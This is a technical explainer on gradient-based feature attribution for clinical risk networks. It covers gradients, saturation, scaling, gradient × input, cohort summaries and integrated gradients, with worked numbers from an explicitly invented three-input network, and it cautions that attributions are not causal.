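# Gradient-Based Feature Attribution in Clinical Neural Networks: How It Works, How Stable It Is, and Why It Is Not Causal

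## Clinical prediction networks and the question an attribution answers

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A clinical prediction network is a neural network that uses a patient's measurements to estimate a risk, such as the risk of dying before leaving hospital. Feature attribution describes how one such estimate depends on each measurement, or input feature, by assigning each a number. Gradient-based methods calculate these numbers from the gradient, which is the rate at which the network's output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

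Clinicians already see short versions of such lists. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert in two emergency departments in San Diego. The alert runs on COMPOSER, a network that predicts sepsis (a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs), and gives nurses a warning along with the model's "top reasons" for it.

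A clinician might open a patient's record and see "90% risk" above a bar chart. The longest bar is for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. A shorter bar on the same side is for a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and a very short bar for heart rate points the other way. The clinician might have three different questions. The first is what the network's output responds to, such as whether the score would have changed if the lactate had been a little higher. The second is why this patient's score differs from another's, such as a typical patient's. The third is what would change the patient's outcome, such as whether the patient would be more likely to survive if someone stopped the drug or lowered the lactate. A chart computed from the network alone can address the first two questions, but it can't show what treatment would do.

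*Visualizing Risk Prediction Models* (2015) gives the usual reading of these charts, in which the largest bar marks the predictor that contributes most to the score and hence to the risk. The paper considered additive models, which multiply each predictor by a fixed weight and sum the results, so each bar is one term of the sum. A neural network does not supply such a term for each predictor. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that a network with d inputs has d unknown scores but only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. Every method therefore needs a further rule to choose among them, and that rule determines what the bars measure.

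*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) explains that sensitivity analysis and decomposition differ even for a plain weighted sum. Sensitivity analysis returns the size of each weight, or its square, regardless of the patient's values. Decomposition divides the score among the inputs, so it returns each input's weight times its value. Suppose a drug has a large weight but the patient is not taking it, so its input is zero. Sensitivity analysis then correctly gives the drug a high number, and decomposition correctly gives it zero.

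Experimental support for distinguishing sensitivity from attribution comes from weather science. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic toy model of a heated fluid with three known equations. From these equations, they could derive what a correct sensitivity and a correct attribution should look like without using the network. They found that the families of methods answered different questions, rather than giving better or worse estimates of one true explanation. The network's explanations could also differ most from the physics where its forecasts were best. The same check isn't possible for a clinical network because there are no known governing equations for a septic patient.

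The questions do get mixed up in clinical displays. The screen in *DeepAISE* (2019), a paper on another sepsis network, shows a risk score next to the "most relevant features contributing to the risk score". A nurse would naturally take those features as the reasons this patient's score is high. But according to the survey *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022), the numbers behind the display are gradients of the risk score, which describe how small changes in the features would change the current score.

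It is even easier to misread an attribution as evidence about treatment. *Time and event-specific deep learning for personalized risk assessment* (Pieszko, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that predicts death and cardiac events from heart scans and 15 clinical features. For one 41-year-old woman with a weakened heart, a raised resting heart rate was among the main contributors to a high predicted risk of death, according to SHAP, a method that does not rely on gradients. The researchers reset the heart rate to 70 in the model's input, saw the average predicted risk fall by 36%, and presented this as what good guideline-based management could achieve. But they had computed only the network's output for a changed input. Whether slowing her heart would protect her depends on why it was fast, and the same paper warns that SHAP values do not imply causal relations. *Opening the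 black box of neural networks*, a tutorial for clinicians, makes a similar slip when it offers as a sample interpretation that a patient is "very likely to die because he/she is very old and uses vasopressors". Its closing paragraph acknowledges that a prediction model may not support causal interpretations.

### From a patient's record to a risk

The inputs are the numerical data in the hospital's records. The network in *Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Based on Recurrent Neural Networks* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2021) predicted acute kidney injury up to seven days ahead from 107 variables. It took laboratory values such as creatinine and sodium as daily means, vital signs as the day's mean, highest and lowest readings, and drugs known to harm the kidney as categories. The researchers sorted diagnosis codes into 17 disease groups before entering them. A network that reads electrocardiograms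 takes the raw trace instead. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) treats the recording as a grid of leads by time points, in which each cell is a feature. A ten-second recording from 12 leads at 500 samples a second has 60,000 features, and an attribution assigns a number to each.

These quantities come in different units, so developers rescale them. Standardisation subtracts the training patients' average and divides by their standard deviation, so the result is the number of standard deviations above or below average. Kim and colleagues report a mean heart rate of 78.6 beats a minute in their training patients, with a standard deviation of 14.4, so a heart rate of 70 would become −0.6. Their own network used min–max rescaling instead, which sends the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. An input of zero can therefore represent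 the average value in one network and the lowest recorded value in another, which matters for any method that compares patients with an all-zero input.

Clinical records also have missing values. To predict which surgical patients would die before discharge, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model*, divided each operation into five-minute intervals. They filled gaps by drawing a straight line between two readings or carrying the last reading forward. They also gave the network a flag for each variable, set to 0 for a value measured in that interval and 1 for a filled-in value. These flags are inputs too, so an attribution can assign them a share of the prediction.

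How often staff measure something depends partly on how ill they think the patient is, so a flag can carry real information, but it also reflects one hospital's habits. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, which was designed to keep the network from exploiting those habits. It multiplies each standardised value by a factor that starts at 1 for a fresh measurement and shrinks towards 0 as the measurement ages. At the factor's initial setting, a day-old value is multiplied by about 0.54. Zero is the average on a standardised scale, so an ageing lactate value gradually moves towards the average.

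After this preparation the numbers enter the network proper. A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple bending function. The commonest is the rectified linear unit, ReLU, which returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The outputs of one layer of hidden units serve as inputs to the next. The bend in each hidden unit's response keeps the stack of layers from reducing to a single weighted sum, so the network can represent a measurement that matters only above some threshold or only in combination with another. COMPOSER is small, with layers of 40 and 25 units. The network of Huang and colleagues, which processes data from the operation interval by interval and retains information from earlier intervals, has 665,029 adjustable parameters.

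The last layer adds its evidence into one number, F, which can be anything from very negative to very positive. In most risk networks F is on the log-odds scale. If p is the probability of the event, then

F = ln(p / (1 − p)), and so p = 1 / (1 + e^(−F))

A log-odds of 0 is a risk of 50%. The same change in log-odds changes the risk less near 0% or 100% than near 50%. A rise of 1 in log-odds takes one patient from 20% to 40%, but takes another from 90% only to 96%. Attributions of the log-odds therefore differ from attributions of the probability, and a chart should be labelled with the scale it uses. *Opening the black box of neural networks* plots its results in log-odds first and then redraws them as probabilities, on the grounds that most clinical readers cannot interpret log-odds.

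The network's weights start at random values. During training, developers run data from past patients with known outcomes through the network, and an algorithm repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that lowers a measure of error. For yes-or-no outcomes, that measure is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the actual outcome. If the network predicts a 90% chance of death, the error is 0.11 if the patient dies and 2.30 if the patient lives. This calculation does not distinguish inputs that cause the outcome from inputs that merely accompany it. If patients on vasopressors die more often because doctors give vasopressors to patients in shock, a positive weight on the drug still lowers the error.

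A displayed 90% does not always mean that 90 in 100 such patients have the event. Huang and colleagues' network ranks patients well. In the Seoul test set, it scored a patient who died higher than one who survived about 94% of the time. But its raw percentages were far from the observed death rates. The researchers fitted a line relating predicted to observed log-odds, with slope 0.35 and intercept −4.06, and on that line a raw output of 90% corresponds to a death rate of about 4%. This is probably partly because they weighted deaths more heavily during training, since only 0.5% of all patients died. They advise each hospital to recalibrate before using the scores. An attribution explains the network's output, whether or not that output is close to the true risk.

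Huang and colleagues use "sensitivity" in three senses. It can mean the share of deaths that an alert catches, a robustness check in which they removed the last 30 minutes of every operation and scored the patients again, or a formal property of an attribution method. In the attribution literature, "sensitivity analysis" means measuring how a network's output responds to its inputs. This is unrelated to the sensitivity of a diagnostic test or to rerunning a study under other assumptions.

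### An invented network for the worked numbers

Hundreds of thousands of weights are too many to follow by hand, so the worked numbers come from an invented risk network with three inputs. Nobody fitted it to patients, and its risks have no medical standing. The choice of inputs is at least realistic: lactate and vasopressor exposure are among the predictors that explanations often highlight, according to *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of sepsis models for intensive care. The log-odds of the invented network are

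F = −4 + 2h(L) + 0.02H + 0.8V

where L is lactate in millimoles per litre, H is heart rate in beats per minute, and V is 1 if the patient is receiving a vasopressor and 0 if not. The inputs stay in their ordinary units, without standardisation, to keep the arithmetic readable. The function h comes from two hidden units:

h(L) = ReLU(L − 1) − ReLU(L − 3)

Below a lactate of 1, both units output zero. Between 1 and 3, only ReLU(L − 1) is active, and h rises from 0 to 2. Above 3, the other unit switches on and cancels any further rise, so h stays at 2 however high the lactate goes. Real patients have lactate values on both sides of 3. Among the septic patients studied by Boussina and colleagues, the median was 2.4 and the interquartile range was 1.6 to 4.3.

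Two invented patients go with the network. One, called simply the patient, has a lactate of 5, a heart rate of 70 and a vasopressor running. Here h(5) = 4 − 2 = 2, so

F = −4 + 2 × 2 + 0.02 × 70 + 0.8 = 2.2

which is a risk of 90%. The other is the typical patient, with a lactate of 1.5, a heart rate of 80 and no vasopressor. Here h(1.5) = 0.5, and

F = −4 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 80 + 0 = −1.4

which is a risk of 20%.

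| Invented case | Lactate (L) | Heart rate (H) | Vasopressor (V) | Log-odds (F) | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | 5 | 70 | 1 | 2.2 | 90% |
| The typical patient | 1.5 | 80 | 0 | −1.4 | 20% |

The two differ by 3.6 in log-odds, or 70 percentage points in risk. The patient has the lower heart rate but a much higher risk.

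## The gradient: how much the predicted risk responds to a small change

If the invented patient's heart rate were 71 instead of 70, the term 0.02H would grow by 0.02 and the log-odds would rise from 2.2 to 2.22. That rate, 0.02 per beat, is the partial derivative of the log-odds with respect to heart rate. In general, for input number i,

∂F/∂xᵢ = the limit, as h shrinks to 0, of [F(x₁, …, xᵢ + h, …, x_d) − F(x₁, …, x_d)] / h

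As h gets smaller, the change in the output divided by h approaches a value called the derivative. The gradient is the list of derivatives for all the inputs, though people also call a single entry a gradient, as in "the gradient for heart rate."

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justify using gradients on image-classification networks by starting from a weighted sum, where the derivative with respect to each input is that input's weight. Near any one image, they approximate the network with the linear function that best matches it there, and the gradient gives that function's weights. The same reasoning applies to a patient's record, but only near that record, and the approximation can be very poor a short distance away.

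### How backpropagation computes it

One way to get a gradient is to nudge each input in turn and rerun the network. For the ten-second electrocardiogram with 60,000 features, that means 60,000 extra runs. Backpropagation gets every derivative from one forward pass and one backward pass. Developers use the same algorithm in training to find how the error changes with each weight. Here the weights stay fixed, and the algorithm finds how the output changes with each input.

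The computer first runs the network forward and stores the total that enters each hidden unit. It then works back from the output, keeping a running product. At each connection it multiplies the product by the connection's weight, and at each hidden unit it multiplies by the slope of the unit's activation function at the stored total. For a ReLU, that slope is 1 if the total was positive and 0 if it was negative. If several routes lead from one input to the output, the computer adds their products. This is the chain rule of calculus. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) writes it as an alternating product of weight matrices and slope matrices, and describes a software package that computes these derivatives for small networks.

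In the invented patient, lactate is 5, so the two hidden units receive totals of 4 and 2. Both totals are positive, so both slopes are 1. The route from lactate to the output through the first unit contributes 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, and the route through the second contributes 1 × 1 × (−2) = −2, so the lactate gradient is 0. Heart rate and vasopressor connect directly to the output with weights of 0.02 and 0.8, so the gradient for lactate, heart rate and vasopressor is (0, 0.02, 0.8). In the typical patient, lactate is 1.5, so the second unit receives −1.5 and its slope is 0. Only the first route contributes, and the lactate gradient is 2.

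Some software changes the rule at the ReLU. Guided backpropagation, for example, also discards any negative product that reaches the ReLU on the backward pass, so its result is no longer a gradient. In the invented patient, it would drop the −2 route and give lactate a score of 2, as if the predicted risk were still rising. Wang and colleagues call this inability to identify negative influences a clear drawback. Simonyan and colleagues' maps keep the true gradient but plot only its size, which is fine for finding a dog in a photograph but doesn't show whether a measurement raises or lowers the predicted risk.

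### Why lactate gets zero

Lactate has a gradient of zero in the patient, even though it is the main reason the score is high. Lowering it from 5 to 1.5 in the network's input, with the other two inputs unchanged, takes the log-odds from 2.2 to −0.8 and the risk from 90% to 31%. The gradient is zero because the network's response to lactate saturates. The output rises steeply as lactate approaches 3, but does not change with lactate above that level.

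The gradient for lactate is correctly zero, because a small change in lactate would not change the predicted risk. A lactate of 4 or 6 would also give 90%. But it would be wrong to conclude that lactate did not matter. A chart that ranked inputs by gradient would put the vasopressor first and show no bar for lactate.

Removing an input can also fail to show that it matters. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until that sum reaches 1, then stays level. When both inputs equal 1, both gradients are zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged because the other keeps the sum at 1. A clinical network could respond this way to two blood tests that indicate the same risk.

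*ISeeU* (2019), a paper on a network that predicts death in the ICU, lists saturation among the problems of gradient methods and uses DeepLIFT instead. DeepLIFT, developed by Shrikumar and colleagues, works from differences between the patient and a reference. Integrated gradients also addresses saturation, by averaging the gradient along a path from a reference to the patient.

Many older networks use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve g that runs from 0 to 1, in place of the ReLU, so they don't have the completely flat stretches of the invented network. *Ensemble Fractional Sensitivity*, a study of decoding wrist movement from the firing of neurons, gives the derivative for such a network. Each hidden unit contributes a factor g(1 − g), which is at most 0.25 and approaches zero at both ends of the curve. The gradient never quite reaches zero, but a strongly activated unit can bring it close enough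 to have the same practical effect as a zero gradient.

### The scale changes the number

All these gradients are in log-odds. The slope of the curve that turns log-odds into risk is p(1 − p), so on the probability scale

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

For the patient, p(1 − p) is 0.90 × 0.10, or about 0.09. One extra beat per minute adds 0.02 × 0.09 = 0.0018 to the predicted risk, or 0.18 percentage points. For the typical patient, at 20%, p(1 − p) is about 0.16, and one extra beat per minute adds 0.32 points. The network has no term that combines heart rate with lactate, but the effect of heart rate on the risk still depends on lactate, because lactate changes p. *Marginal Effects* (Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski, 2019) makes this point to doctors about logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through the same curve.

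Within one patient the factor is the same for every input, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it differs between patients and makes comparisons between them unreliable. At a predicted risk of 99.9% the factor is 0.001, so every bar on a probability chart shrinks almost to nothing, however strong the evidence for the prediction. Using log-odds avoids this second kind of saturation. Probabilities are also harder to interpret when a network predicts several competing outcomes, since one outcome can become more probable merely because the scores of the others fell. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores for this reason when they generated images to match a class.

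A gradient's size also depends on the input's units. The vasopressor's gradient is forty times that of heart rate, but one unit of vasopressor is the difference between receiving the drug and not receiving it, while one beat per minute is a trivial change. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore advise normalising the inputs first. Standardising an input multiplies its gradient by the input's standard deviation. With the standard deviation of 14.4 beats per minute that Kim and colleagues reported, the heart-rate gradient becomes 0.29. For a yes/no input that is "yes" in a fraction q of patients, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). If one patient in ten receives a vasopressor, this is 0.3 and the drug's gradient becomes 0.24, slightly below that of heart rate. If half of them receive it, the drug's gradient becomes 0.40, which is again larger than that of heart rate.

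Standardising removes the arbitrary unit, but the same network applied to the same person then ranks the inputs differently depending on whose records supplied the standard deviation. Min–max rescaling instead multiplies the gradient by the input's full range, which a single extreme reading can widen.

### Steps instead of slopes

The gradient can be badly wrong for larger changes. In the typical patient, the lactate gradient on the probability scale is 2 × 0.16, or 32 percentage points per millimole. Extending that slope from a lactate of 1.5 to 5 would give a risk of about 131%, but the network's actual output is 83%. The slope is inaccurate even for a one-unit rise to 2.5, which adds 45 points rather than 32.

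In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) argue on these grounds for replacing derivatives with forward differences. A forward difference is the change in the prediction when an input moves by a stated amount. "Two more units of lactate would add so many points" is easier to understand than a slope, and it gives the exact change in the network's prediction. However, someone has to choose the size of the step, and a long one may end at a combination of values that hardly any training patient had, where the network is least reliable. A forward difference also hides the shape of the curve. A step from 1.5 to 5, for example, would not show that the whole rise took place before 3. The paper therefore proposes also reporting a measure of how far the function departs from a straight line between the two ends.

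The case for using a step instead of the derivative is much stronger for a yes/no input, because the derivative describes a change that cannot happen. No patient has a vasopressor value of 0.99 or 1.01. In the invented network, the derivative of the log-odds with respect to the drug input happens to equal the effect of switching the drug on, 0.8, but only because that input enters as a plain weighted term. Suppose the term 0.8V is replaced with 1.6 × ReLU(V − 0.5). Every possible patient still gets the same risk, because the new term is also 0 when V = 0 and 0.8 when V = 1. But the derivative is now 1.6 for patients on the drug and 0 for patients off it.

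The example also counts against the claim in *NeuralSens* that once a network predicts precisely enough, its derivatives will be the same regardless of training conditions and structure. The same problem can arise with continuous inputs. Adding 0.01 × sin(100H) to the log-odds would change them by at most 0.01 but could change the heart-rate gradient by as much as 1, fifty times its original size. Where there are patients, accurate predictions constrain the function's slope much less than its value.

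The alternative for a yes/no input is to run the network twice:

effect of switching input i = F(with xᵢ = 1) − F(with xᵢ = 0)

*Design of synthetic bacterial communities for predictable plant phenotypes* defines sensitivity as the change in the prediction when an input switches from absent to present, since each of its inputs records only whether a bacterium is present. In a weighted sum, this change equals the input's weight in every case. When inputs interact, it also depends on what else is present. For an input with several categories, such as type of surgery, Scholbeck and colleagues describe the usual extension, in which the analyst takes one category as the starting point and records the change on moving to each of the others.

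On the probability scale, the gradient differs from the effect of switching an input off, even in the original invented network. The derivative for the vasopressor input is 0.8 × 0.09, or about 7 percentage points per unit. Switching the input off lowers the log-odds from 2.2 to 1.4, which lowers the risk by 10 points, from 90% to 80%.

### Gradient × input

The vasopressor's gradient is 0.8 whether or not the patient is on the drug. A common remedy is to multiply each gradient by the input's value, just as decomposition multiplies weights by values in a plain weighted sum. For the patient this gives

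lactate 0 × 5 = 0, heart rate 0.02 × 70 = 1.4, vasopressor 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, describes gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. The heart-rate score of 1.4 therefore compares the patient with someone whose heart has stopped. Shrikumar and colleagues describe this as implicitly using an all-zero reference.

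The table gives one patient's heart-rate score under three codings, which set zero at different heart rates but leave the predictions unchanged. The middle row uses the average and standard deviation from Kim and colleagues' patients, and the last row assumes that recorded rates ranged from 30 to 180.

| Coding of heart rate | Patient's value | Gradient (log-odds) | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
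| Beats per minute | 70 | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| Standardised | −0.60 | 0.288 | −0.17 |
| Min–max | 0.27 | 3 | 0.8 |

The sign flips between the first two rows. In beats per minute, heart rate appears to be the largest contributor to a high risk, but after standardisation it lowers the risk slightly. The size of the unit cancels out of the product, so the sign changes only because zero has moved. Neither sign is a mistake, since a heart rate of 70 is above zero and below the average.

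The three scores for the patient add up to 2.2, which equals the log-odds only because the network's constant of −4 happens to cancel the 4 that lactate had added before it saturated. For the typical patient, the products are 3, 1.6 and 0, which add up to 4.6, but the log-odds are −1.4.

Multiplying the gradient by the input does not fix saturation, because a zero gradient still gives a zero score. It can also make jumps worse. If the patient's lactate were 2.99, its gradient would be 2 and its score 5.98, but at 3.01 the score would be 0. The predicted risk rises only from 89.8% to 90.0%, and the two readings differ by far less than anyone would act on. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, softens such jumps. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a score among inputs, has the same problems in its basic form. *Not Just a Black Box* shows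 that this form reduces to gradient × input in networks built from straight-line pieces such as ReLUs.

### From one patient to many

Researchers often want to know how an input affects a network's output in general, and clinical work on this began well before the image papers. In 1992 Baxt published an analysis of a network that identified heart attacks, using the records of 706 patients with chest pain. Baxt measured the differential network output, which is the difference in the network's output when one clinical input changes and the patient's other inputs stay the same. This is a finite difference rather than a gradient.

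*A neural network trained to identify the presence of myocardial infarction* (Baxt, 1993) found that for 8 of the 20 inputs, the effects fell into two separate clusters, which averaging would have hidden. The same clinical finding could count heavily in one patient and very differently in another. On 350 test cases, a purely linear network with the same inputs made 21 errors and the nonlinear network made 9, so the nonlinearity seems to have helped.

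A year later, *A Neural Network Trained to Identify the Presence of Myocardial Infarction* (Baxt, 1994) explained the clusters. It examined the patients in whom an input had markedly different effects and traced the difference to the values of their other inputs. Some of the combinations contradicted what doctors learn about the signs of a heart attack. Baxt suggested that the network might owe its accuracy to associations outside accepted teaching. That is possible, but a network can also learn peculiarities of one hospital's patients, and the size of an effect on the output can't distinguish these explanations. Baxt and White (1995), in *Bootstrapping Confidence Intervals for Clinical Input Variable Effects*, later computed confidence intervals for effects of this kind.

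*NeuralSens* condenses the gradients of a whole cohort into three numbers for each input: the mean, the standard deviation and the root mean square. If sₙ is the gradient for patient n, and there are N patients,

mean = (1/N) Σ sₙ  root mean square = √[(1/N) Σ sₙ²]

The mean gradient can hide a network's response to a feature, because positive and negative gradients cancel. Potassium, for example, is dangerous when it is too low and when it is too high. If a network has learnt this, and half the patients have a potassium gradient of +0.5 and half −0.5, the mean is 0, although the network responds to potassium in every patient. The root mean square is 0.5, because squaring removes the signs before averaging. *Dynamic modeling of PISA achievement scores*, a study of school test results, averages the absolute values instead, which also prevents cancellation.

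An invented cohort of ten patients shows what each of the three numbers adds. Four have a lactate between 1 and 3, where the gradient is 2, and the other six have lactate values where it is 0.

| Input | Mean | Standard deviation | Root mean square | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1.26 | 2 |
| Heart rate | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Vasopressor | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The mean alone does not distinguish lactate from vasopressor. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2025), in *Metric tools for sensitivity analysis with applications to neural networks*, take a standard deviation near zero as a sign that the input acts linearly, and one far from zero as a sign that it acts nonlinearly. The rule works here because the gradients are in log-odds. In probabilities, each gradient would be multiplied by p(1 − p), which varies from patient to patient, so all three inputs would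 seem nonlinear.

The same paper warns that any such summary can hide an input that matters a lot in only a few patients. If only 1% of a cohort had a lactate between 1 and 3, the mean gradient for lactate would be 0.02, the same as for heart rate. The paper proposes raising the absolute gradients to a power α, averaging them, taking the α-th root, and plotting the result as α increases. The result is the mean absolute gradient at α = 1 and the root mean square at α = 2, and it approaches the largest gradient in the cohort as α grows. For heart rate the curve would stay level at 0.02, while for lactate it would rise from 0.02 at α = 1 to 0.2 at α = 2 and then towards 2. At very large α, however, the curve depends on a single patient, so one faulty record could produce the same rise.

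Scholbeck and colleagues prefer to use a decision tree to split the cohort into groups of patients with similar effects, then average within each group. For lactate in the invented network, a good split would show that predicted risk is flat below 1, climbs from 1 to 3 and is flat again above 3. That is more useful to a clinician than any of the single numbers. The other common shortcut is to calculate one effect for a patient with the average value of every feature, but Norton and colleagues point out that this patient may be "20% diabetic".

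### Profiles and weights

Lek's profile method plots the prediction as one input moves across its range while the others stay at a chosen level. It draws a separate curve for each level, such as the other inputs' lowest values, their 20th percentiles and so on up to their highest values. The slope of a curve at any point is the gradient there. For lactate, the plot would show the climb and both flat stretches. In the example in *Opening the black box of neural networks*, the curves for white blood cell count varied widely with the level of the other inputs, an interaction that one average slope would have hidden.

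A patient with the lowest recorded value of every input probably does not exist. *Identification of the risk for liver fibrosis on CHB patients*, a study of people with chronic hepatitis B, stays closer to the middle of the data by moving each input of its network between one standard deviation below and one above its average, with the others held at their averages. *Predicting knee pain severity in professional distance runners using gaussian process regression*, which uses a different kind of model, varies each input while keeping the rest at each runner's own values. The fixed values therefore come from a real runner, though the altered combination may still be unlikely. The paper describes its derivatives as model sensitivity "rather than causal evidence".

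Weight-based scores can be calculated without patient data. Garson's method multiplies the absolute weights along each route from an input to the output, adds the products for each input, and rescales the totals into shares. Olden's method keeps the signs and skips the rescaling. In the invented network, the two lactate routes have products of 2 and −2. If the direct weights of the other two inputs count as routes, Garson's method gives lactate 4 out of 4.82, or 83% of the importance, while Olden's gives it 0. Each method's score is the same for every patient, including the typical one, whose lactate gradient is 2. Neither method uses the hidden units' biases, which set the thresholds at 1 and 3.

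The choice may matter less in practice than this example suggests. *Entering the Black Box of Neural Networks* (accepted in 2002 but published in 2018) examined a network that predicted pneumonia in emergency patients. The researchers removed or scrambled inputs in five ways, some with retraining and some without. The important predictors agreed with those from an analysis of the weights and from logistic regression on the same data. The agreement with logistic regression suggests that the network was close to a weighted sum, in which case all these methods should give similar answers.

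## Integrated gradients: positive and negative contributions measured from a reference

The gradient at the invented patient's lactate of 5 misses the climb in predicted risk at lower values. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, captures that climb by averaging the gradient over the whole way from a reference to the patient. For a patient x and a reference x′, feature i gets the contribution

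contributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient for feature i along a straight line from the reference (α = 0) to the patient (α = 1). In practice the calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a reference, such as the typical patient.
2. Create a series of inputs at equal intervals along the straight line from the reference to the patient.
3. Run backpropagation at each of these inputs and average the gradients, feature by feature.
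4. Multiply each average by the change in that feature, xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
5. Add up the contributions and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If they disagree, go back and use more inputs.

On the line from the typical patient to this patient, lactate is 1.5 + 3.5α. It reaches 3 at α = 0.43, so the lactate gradient is 2 on the first 43% of the path and 0 on the rest. The average gradient is 0.857, and multiplying it by the 3.5 change in lactate gives a contribution of 3.0. The other two gradients are constant.

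| Input | Typical patient | Patient | Change | Average gradient | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 1.5 | 5 | +3.5 | 0.857 | +3.0 |
| Heart rate | 80 | 70 | −10 | 0.02 | −0.2 |
| Vasopressor | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Total | | | | | +3.6 |

Lactate now has by far the longest bar, and the bars add up to exactly the difference between the two patients' log-odds, 2.2 and −1.4. Heart rate has a negative bar because a faster heart raises the network's score and this patient's heart is slower than the typical patient's.

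The halfway point on this path has a lactate of 3.25, a heart rate of 75 and a vasopressor value of 0.5. No patient has these values, but the method still relies on the network's gradient there.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right answer, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. In the invented network, using 20 points gives lactate a contribution of 2.8 instead of 3.0. This makes the total 3.4, which is nearly 6% too low, so the analyst would use more points after the check in step 5. With 300 points, lactate's contribution is 2.99. The check can't detect a poor choice of reference, because the contributions add up correctly whatever the reference is.

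The same procedure also works on the predicted probability. Lactate contributes +61 percentage points, heart rate −3 and the vasopressor +12, which add up to the 70-point rise from 20% to 90%. Lactate's share of the total rises from 83% to 87% because its whole increase occurs early in the path, where a given change in log-odds changes the probability most.

### The axioms and what they leave open

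Sundararajan and colleagues first looked for an experiment that would show whether an attribution was good. They considered scrambling the pixels with the highest scores and measuring how far the prediction fell. But a scrambled image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction could fall for that reason instead. They could not think of a test that distinguished a bad attribution from a badly behaved network or unusual data, so they started from axioms, which are properties that any reasonable attribution should have.

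Completeness means that the contributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), but it does not guarantee that any single contribution is right. A method that gave each of the three inputs 1.2 would be complete, and so would one that gave all 3.6 to heart rate. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) points out that the original proposition that integrated gradients is complete is false in general and needs a technical condition. For a ReLU network, completeness can fail when a stretch of the path runs exactly along one of the network's bends, where the gradient does not exist.

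The sensitivity axiom applies when a patient and a reference differ in only one feature. If their predictions differ, that feature must get a nonzero contribution. The gradient fails this axiom for the invented patient's lactate, while any complete method satisfies it. The axiom does not cover real patients, who differ from a reference in dozens of features at once. A companion axiom, often called dummy, requires a contribution of zero for any feature that does not affect the network's output. However, a feature that does affect the output can also get a contribution of zero.

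Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same contributions, however different their weights. It does not guarantee that contributions stay the same when a hospital retrains its network, because the new network is a different function even if it is equally accurate.

Integrated gradients fixes one problem that the axiom doesn't cover. Replacing the vasopressor term 0.8V with 1.6 × ReLU(V − 0.5) doubled the drug's gradient without changing any patient's risk. Along the path from no drug to drug, the new gradient is 0 for the first half and 1.6 for the second. It averages 0.8, so the drug's contribution is still 0.8.

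Integrated gradients also satisfies affine scale invariance, an axiom that *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains. If developers shift or stretch a feature's scale and adjust the network and the reference to match, the contributions stay the same. Gradient × input lacks this property, which is why its heart-rate score changed sign when the coding changed. With the typical patient as the reference, integrated gradients gives heart rate a contribution of −0.2 whether it is coded in beats per minute, in standard deviations or on a min–max scale. This requires the reference to describe the same patient in every coding, which an all-zero input does not.

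More than one method satisfies these axioms. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the reference to the patient, but averaging gradients along any other path between them also gives complete contributions. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Some methods that average over several paths also do this. One is the Shapley value, the idea from game theory behind SHAP. It switches the features one at a time from their reference values to the patient's values, in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature makes.

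The paper compares integrated gradients with Shapley's rule on the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two inputs, using a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the whole change of 1 and gives x₂ nothing. Shapley's rule changes the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders. The output rises only when the later of the two changes, so each gets ½. If a clinical network raised its predicted risk only when two blood tests were both abnormal, an integrated gradients chart would show one bar and a Shapley chart would show two equal bars, and both would satisfy completeness. The paper calls a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

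In the invented network, this choice doesn't change the attributions for the log-odds, because the log-odds are a sum of one term per feature. Every path gives 3.0, −0.2 and 0.8, and so does the Shapley value. The methods can give different values when features interact. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey more than a hundred works on these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions. They ask researchers to report the reference and the path along with the chart.

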